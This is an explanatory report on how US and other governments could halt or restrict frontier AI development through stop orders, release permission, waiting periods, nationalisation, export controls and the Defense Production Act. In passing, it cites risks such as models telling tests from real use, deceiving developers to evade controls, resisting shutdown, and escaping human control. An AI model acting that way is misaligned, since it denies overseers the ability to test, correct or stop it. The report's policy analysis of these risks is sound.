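# Halting or restricting advanced AI research: stop orders, nationalisation, secrecy, workplace bans and the problem of enforcement

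## What a government would be trying to restrict

The main ways a government could restrict the building and use of the most capable AI systems are to order the work to stop, nationalise it, impose official secrecy or ban AI in the workplace. The companies and state bodies that train these systems are called frontier developers, and American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most proposed restrictions concern transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did.

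US states have converged on requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), and laws such as California's also require them to report serious incidents. As of December 2026, no federal statute expressly lets the government halt frontier training, and three bills that would let it block dangerous models are still proposals (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The White House has a voluntary agreement with six AI companies on auditors and safety teams (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

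### What goes into a frontier model

Building a frontier model takes chips, algorithms, data and skilled people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, put the cost of assembling these for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Engineers call the chips' calculating capacity "compute". A few factories make virtually all of the best chips, and developers install them by the thousand in data centres that are hard to hide. Chips are therefore the easiest ingredient for a state to find and count, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats compute as the main point at which governments could intervene.

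Algorithms are the methods a developer uses to turn compute and data into a working model. They spread through published papers, code and employees who change jobs. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that reduces the compute needed for a given capability, and developers use a great deal of compute on experiments in search of it. Chips alone do not make up for a lack of algorithmic progress. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained on more data than any previous model. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that xAI lacked the other companies' improvements in method.

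Data means text, images, code and recordings, and sometimes the output of other models. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is distillation, which lets a follower pick up part of a leader's capability without repeating the leader's work. As for people, those who can meaningfully advance the frontier are still a fairly small group, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. (Both of the papers with Barnett's name on them come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.)

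### Training, inference and weights

A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that expresses its strength. During training, software feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A shorter stage, post-training, then shapes the model for uses such as answering questions as an assistant or writing code. The developer ends up with a file of weights.

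Inference means running the finished model. When a user types a question, chips apply the model's weights to it to compute an answer. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few.

The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models are valuable to researchers and small firms, but the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models. Even a model that its developer never releases exists in many copies, because training spreads the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions.

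A government could order a company to delete a model, see the order obeyed, and still be unable to prove the deletion to a rival state. That would require verification, a way for one party to gain justified confidence that another is keeping to a rule. Barnett describes the verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem.

Until training ends, a government has to watch a limited number of very large clusters, but afterwards it may have to watch every machine big enough to run the model. A year before *The Closing Window*, Barnett and two co-authors argued that once a dangerous system exists, rules about training become less relevant and governance has to turn to inference.

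Inference is harder to control when the unwanted use requires little of it. A criminal who wants help with an attack may need only one copy of a model running on a few chips. Replacing office staff across a whole economy would require a vast number of copies running at once, and these would fill data centres that are hard to hide. A state would therefore probably find it much easier to shut down mass use than occasional misuse.

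### What a compute threshold measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. A compute threshold is a legal limit stated in FLOP. A strict threshold makes training above the limit illegal or subject to permission, but governments have so far used milder ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and attaches extra obligations to it.

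According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations (FLOP). At that rate, reaching the Biden order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 16,000 H100s ten weeks. The draft would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of that threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times the draft's limit. Limiting what the finished model can do would be preferable, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft limits compute instead because operations are relatively easy to define and count.

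The total computation used to train a model can be counted, but it only loosely tracks the model's danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now get much of their improvement from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used (inference). Longer inference adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found none that imposes obligations based on inference.

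A fixed compute threshold also covers a different set of models each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest known training run, Grok 4's, used roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP. No model in its data had passed 10²⁶ FLOP before February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Algorithmic progress also allows smaller training runs to produce the same abilities, so a limit set at a safe level today may be too high later.

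### Why governments might want restrictions

One reason is that AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. In the worst cases that Barnett and colleagues consider, systems pursuing unintended goals disempower humanity or cause its extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release. A ministry could lose control of a model just as a company could, so a government with this fear has reason to stop the training itself, including in its own projects, and to want other states to do the same.

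Weapons and hacking raise a different concern, which is who has access to a model. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that in doing so the company conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Someone with this concern can accept that such a model exists if few people can use it and nobody can steal it.

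Job losses would come from large-scale use of AI. The evidence for this harm is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on work published before December 2025, found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists disagree about how far the losses will go. A government that wants to protect employment would be concerned with whether employers use the models, since weights that sit unused on a server don't displace workers.

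Military advantage is a reason against restriction, because a government that sees AI as a source of strength wants more of it, under its own direction. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which was willing to support lawful national-security work but refused mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. They disagreed over who sets the limits on use, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits. A state could take over its laboratories for military advantage and then speed up their research. Barnett and colleagues, however, count an AI arms race among the dangers that a halt should prevent, so people can cite AI's military value to argue for racing or for stopping. Officials who agree that AI is too important to leave to private companies may therefore disagree about whether to speed it up or halt it.

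### What each measure acts on

Stop orders and nationalisation act on the developer. A halt is a binding stop to training or research beyond a stated limit, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. Under soft nationalisation, the developer stays privately owned but the state controls what it builds, releases or sells. The Cairo Review places outright seizure at the far end of a continuum that begins with measures such as compute licences and priority access for government. It describes the United States as already some way along this continuum.

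A government can restrict knowledge by classifying it, so that only people with security clearance may see it. US law goes further for certain nuclear information, which is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even a private scientist working alone. Workplace bans instead forbid employers or workers to use AI for a given job, task or decision.

An example shows the practical differences. Suppose a company has just finished training a model that can do most office work and most AI research, and has begun to sell access to it. The government finds out the following week.

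The government might order the company to train nothing larger, which would prevent a bigger successor, at least from this company. The existing model would still draft contracts, check accounts and do AI research, because all of that is inference. The research could yield better methods, which might produce a stronger model from a training run small enough to stay under the limit. Barnett singles out models that can automate AI research because they could drive rapid algorithmic progress without any further large training run. An order meant to prevent this would have to cover research and the company's own use of its model, as well as training. If the government had acted a year earlier, before the run began, it would have needed only the training limit.

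Nationalising an AI company would not by itself stop its work. The same staff could run the same model on the same chips and report to an official instead of a board. The state could close the project, use the model for military planning, or keep selling it to offices and collect the revenue. If the state took only a veto over release, it could keep the model off the market and protect office jobs for a time. Research inside the company would continue, but fewer outsiders could see what it was producing.

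Classifying the weights and the training methods would slow down anyone trying to copy the model. The company's cleared staff would carry on as before. Its customers might also keep using the model, since they need only a connection to the company's computers, and jobs would then be lost just as they would have been without the secrecy. Some customers could train a weaker model of their own on its answers. To prevent that, the government would have to restrict access to the model too, which already amounts to controlling the developer. If the company had published the weights in that first week, classification would come too late to get them back.

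A workplace ban would protect the clerks and accountants it covered in the country that passed it, but foreign competitors could still use the model freely. The ban would not stop developers from training models, or anyone from stealing the weights or using them for hacking. Whether it restricted AI research would depend on its wording. A ban on AI in all professional jobs would apply to the developer's own laboratories, because research is professional work too, while a rule covering only hiring decisions or medical advice would not.

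## Ordering private developers to stop

In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may sell or send abroad, to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress from both parties then wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to ask which legal powers the department had relied on, what technical evaluations it had made and what would restore access. In August five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The White House's review of models before release, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary.

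Officials can therefore already hold back a model in practice, using powers that Congress granted for other purposes. Several proposals would create a dedicated stop order. They include a criminal ban on the most capable systems, a requirement for permission before release, a compulsory wait between generations of models, and a freeze on new data centres.

### A ban on superintelligence

The most severe proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would ban anyone from developing or deploying an artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance over a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan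 and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

Most writers use "superintelligence" for something well beyond human ability, but under this definition matching human ability is enough. Its scope would depend largely on how many tasks make a broad range, and on whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert. Frontier models already surpass people in a growing number of fields, so an official who read the definition strictly might find that it covered models now on sale. A model's abilities are also hard to predict, so a company might learn that a training run was criminal only after it had finished.

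A separate pause in the bill would partly address this by stopping all "advanced" AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The sponsors' summary gives no compute threshold for "advanced". Since the pause covers development, companies could presumably keep selling their existing models, unless one met the definition of superintelligence. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

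People who broke or evaded these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

When the sponsors announced the bill in early September 2026, it was unclear how much support it would get (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, it was one of three AI bills with no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

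A ban defined by training compute, like the one in the draft treaty, would remove the guesswork. In Congress, compute has had the milder role of determining which companies must submit their models for evaluation.

### Permission before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would apply to developers whose systems cross a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They would have to take part in a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before deploying a model. On request, they would have to hand over the code, training data and weights. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* reports a penalty of $1 million a day for deploying without complying.

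Reason describes the process as testing and approval, whereas *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it as a duty to disclose. On MIRI's reading, a developer that had disclosed everything could release a model even if the department considered it dangerous. Stronger powers would have to come later. Within 360 days, the department would recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, with licensing and even nationalisation among the options.

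MIRI supports the bill but points out that it requires no disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. A developer could therefore train a very capable system and use it for AI research without telling the department. The fine, $365 million a year, is also small for the companies concerned. A 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The fine would mainly deter companies that do not want to be seen breaking the law.

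Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year later, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By then Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed a rival approach, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Their bill relied mostly on disclosure. Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents, and the Commerce Department would license private organisations to check the largest companies. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, puts the civil penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could help enforce the Act.

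Some of the reporting duties would apply before anyone had been hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. They include unauthorised access to a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The commentary objects that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events.

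Three proposals under consideration in December 2026 would let the government act sooner: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not joined; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. FRONTIER remains the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, but they could train the model before applying.

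The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would cover more stages of a model's development and use. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before sale. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the commerce department's existing testing body, could also impose limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. It could require "meaningful human oversight" of development too, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research.

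*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) outlines a bill with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

People also disagree about how much danger should justify an order. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued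 that this could make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Without such a statute, officials can improvise, as the Commerce Department did with its export controls, but a high legal threshold might prevent them from doing so. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised revisions after the backlash.

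### A wait between generations of models

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate stop. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

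*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation to bring this about. Its most distinctive element is a waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build better models. At the extreme, each model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding. Under the plan, a developer that had produced a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

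The company could meanwhile sell the new model, and its staff could continue research with the old one. The rule would slow only the use of each generation of models to build the next. Amodei would also give evaluators roughly the same access as employees, to help them check whether a company was waiting as required. As a backstop, the government could block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

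Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the likely delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In the project's model, a 60-to-90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain. They are also based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by advancing in small steps.

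Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait of its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because research continued throughout, Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. By the same modelling, the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it. It seems a delay can take away much of a company's lead while hardly changing when the technology arrives. Lifland would prefer a longer wait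 and a cap on the compute companies use for AI research.

California lawmakers introduced a package of bills on 7 December 2026 that includes a stricter measure, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium could conflict with federal law if Congress passes the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

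### A moratorium on new data centres

A second Sanders bill, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. That law would have to stop companies from releasing products that threaten the well-being of working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

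The moratorium would apply from the start, without an official having to judge whether a particular model was dangerous, and only Congress could end it. But companies could keep training and running models in the data centres they already had, and algorithmic progress would let them get more out of the same chips. The moratorium would therefore slow growth in what developers can do, but it would not stop their current work. It would also hold back uses of AI that nobody considers dangerous, since the same data centres serve ordinary customers.

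*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. Amodei had said much the same about slowing down. Neither had offered to stop alone, and a moratorium in one country would meet only part of their condition.

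### Objections to a stop order

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the Hawley-Blumenthal bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". A government office that must clear every model can delay one because it lacks staff or because the administration dislikes the company. Amodei accepts part of this criticism, and wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing risk is so weak, but he still prefers a government veto to leaving the decision with companies.

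The events of 2026 weaken Ball's objection, because officials obstructed models without any such statute. A legal process might give companies more protection than they have now. The objection is strongest against licensing, where an agency can keep a model off the market by being slow. A rule can instead make the public bear the risk of delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses a deadline. This check depends on CAISI having enough staff to evaluate models on time.

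A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would also have the Energy Department collect model weights before deployment. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), Ball's institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, objected that a government copy of the weights could be stolen. It said the department had suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and that foreign hackers breached a nuclear weapons facility in 2025. This is a good argument against collecting weights but not against testing, since evaluators stationed inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, could test a model without moving its weights.

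David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's leaked draft set a high bar for blocking its own products, and Scientific American noted that an earlier call by the company for a pause came days after it filed to sell shares.

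Amodei's plan fits the charge less well. It would let states pass stronger laws and keep companies liable for harm even when they had complied with regulation, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company seeking protection from competitors and courts would probably ask for the opposite. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also distrusts Amodei but reaches a different conclusion from Sacks. Karpf thinks that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that the industry should not be the one to police it. A company's self-interest is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but it is little evidence for or against having them.

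Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a more basic case against restricting AI now. They accept that transformative AI may arrive within ten years and will need government oversight. But they argue that governments have been terrible at predicting technology, and that early rules tend to fail and are then hard to change. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, but to hold off on bans and licensing until the need is clear. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would continue the research.

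In April 2026, Winter and Bullock also wrote that a data-centre moratorium or an international ban had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Congress has since moved towards restriction but has passed nothing. Their point about preparation has held up better, because every licensing bill requires people who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and recruiting them takes years. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay partly reflects this.

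The disagreement is over what happens during those years. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take much longer than a year or two. If the technology might become uncontrollable before an agency is ready, building the agency's capacity without giving it any power to stop development leaves the public exposed. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power is a reasonable compromise because it lets officials act in an obvious crisis without requiring them to write detailed standards immediately.

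### Earlier pauses in biology

Biologists have halted their own research before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One of their worries was that researchers would put genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not naturally have them. No law backed the request, but scientists are generally thought to have followed it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines the following year.

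Several conditions favoured the pause. It was short, and it ended with a practical way to do the experiments, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The researchers knew one another, and most depended on public grants and their colleagues' good opinion. The NIH could withdraw funding from an institution that ignored the guidelines, but it had no such power over companies, which followed them voluntarily. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, filled this gap locally in 1977 with an ordinance on recombinant DNA that applied to private firms as well as to Harvard and MIT.

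Funding was also the main means of restricting gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more transmissible or more harmful to study it. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some of this work, but it lasted about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to enhance influenza, SARS or MERS viruses in this way, but it could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review process for such projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to work out how to limit research done without federal money, including by asking Congress for new powers.

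Laws against human cloning bind private clinics as firmly as universities. After the cloning of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funds for cloning humans and asked private researchers to hold back voluntarily. Congress never passed a national ban, though several states passed their own. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, with up to ten years in prison, but continued to license laboratory research on cloned embryos. No one has shown that a cloned human has ever been born, but these bans have been easy to enforce because cloning a person is medically dangerous and has few customers.

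Frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that made these restrictions work. Investors and customers fund it, so a government cannot end a project by withdrawing a grant. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg described the same difficulty in biology, where most scientists in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely, but many later worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. Like the biologists of 1974, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* know the work from the inside, but their employers decide which models to train. The employees can refuse to take part or resign, but a company can usually replace them unless many leave together.

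Where a developer has no public grant to withdraw, the closest substitute is to refuse it permission to sell its model. A company that cannot release its model loses the revenue that would have paid for the next one. This works slowly against a developer with a large reserve of investors' money, and it may not work at all against one that gains most from using the model in its own research. To stop such a company, a government would need either power over training and internal use, backed by penalties that matter to the company's executives, or control of the chips the work depends on.

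## Nationalisation and control without ownership

A government that controls a frontier developer can order the company's managers to stop a training run without owning the company. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will tighten its control in stages. Officials would first find out what the companies are building, then set conditions on large training runs and risky releases. Later they would run classified projects with the companies and claim priority access to their chips. The government would take over a company only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

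The measures range from reporting duties to full ownership, and each successive one gives officials more to decide. Those that don't involve buying shares cost the government little money, but some have a weak legal basis.

### Reporting duties and early access

A reporting duty gives the government information and leaves every decision with the company. President Biden's 2023 executive order made AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. It relied on the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. The reports placed little burden on the companies, but Republicans still called the requirement overreach, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

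Early access lets officials test a model before the public can use it. In late May 2026 the White House withdrew a planned executive order on early access, and in June it issued a slightly modified version. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which a developer gives the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. Officials test the model against classified benchmarks and agree to keep the company's secrets. If they find something alarming, they can warn the company and start preparing defences, but the order gives them no power to block the release. The developer may lose a month of sales, and the government has to find qualified testers with security clearance.

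The scheme may be less voluntary in practice. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access and regular consultation before any major launch. Their companies have good reason to agree because they need the government's help with chips, power, building permits and contracts. Officials can influence a release this way without any legal power over it, and if a company complies with an informal request, there is no formal order for a court to review.

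### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department temporarily imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released in June 2026. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards, but gave no evidence or details. Public reports suggested that Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted officials. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Much of the evidence remains secret, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

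The restriction cost the government almost nothing and let officials decide who could use a finished model. It did little to stop Anthropic from training a successor or using Fable 5 in its own research. It also showed that the law had not settled who makes such a decision. The Cairo Review describes cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a process, and expects the episode to strengthen the case for a formal one, which the pending bills in Congress would create.

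Cloud companies may come to act like regulators, since they host the models and can watch for misuse. But Amazon has a conflict of interest because it invests in Anthropic and sells its own models.

Sudden restrictions may also push foreign customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which the US government cannot withdraw. If many customers switched, it would have less influence over the models they use.

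### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to put defence contracts ahead of its other work, which goes much further than the information-gathering powers Biden used. Under such an order, an AI company would have to process the government's requests first whenever computing capacity was short. The government pays for what it orders. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.

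Under Title I, the president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Presidents have otherwise made little use of it since the 1950s, so its limits are largely untested.

How far Title I reaches into an AI model depends on what officials demand. If they demanded an existing model without the usage rules in the company's contract, they could argue that they were buying the same product on different terms. The company could answer that the rules are part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government on this point.

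Making a company retrain a model to remove its safeguards would be harder to justify, because the retrained model looks like a new product. The regulations let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training choices count as expression, which courts have not settled. A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest, since refusal carries criminal penalties, and ask a court within days to suspend the order.

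The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to halting AI research. Congress wrote it to increase defence production, and a priority order makes a developer do the government's work sooner. In theory, a president could use the allocation power to ration AI chips away from large training runs. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet defence needs in any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Fear that models are becoming too capable does not show that chips are scarce. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground.

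Congress may narrow Title I of the Defense Production Act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, and as of August 2026 the next expiry date was 30 September. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense records a lapse in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The administration was still turning to the Act in October 2026, to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

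### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in early 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". The Pentagon had accepted a contract with Anthropic that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms or face an order under the Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress had not passed the law to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

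By the Friday, the administration had apparently dropped this threat, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Instead, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that Hegseth was contradicting himself by treating Claude as so essential that the government had to compel access to it while calling its maker a security risk.

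Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". According to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The ruling also blocked the bans on government use of Anthropic's products and on contractors' dealings with the company.

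The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, which it refused to suspend in April and upheld on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

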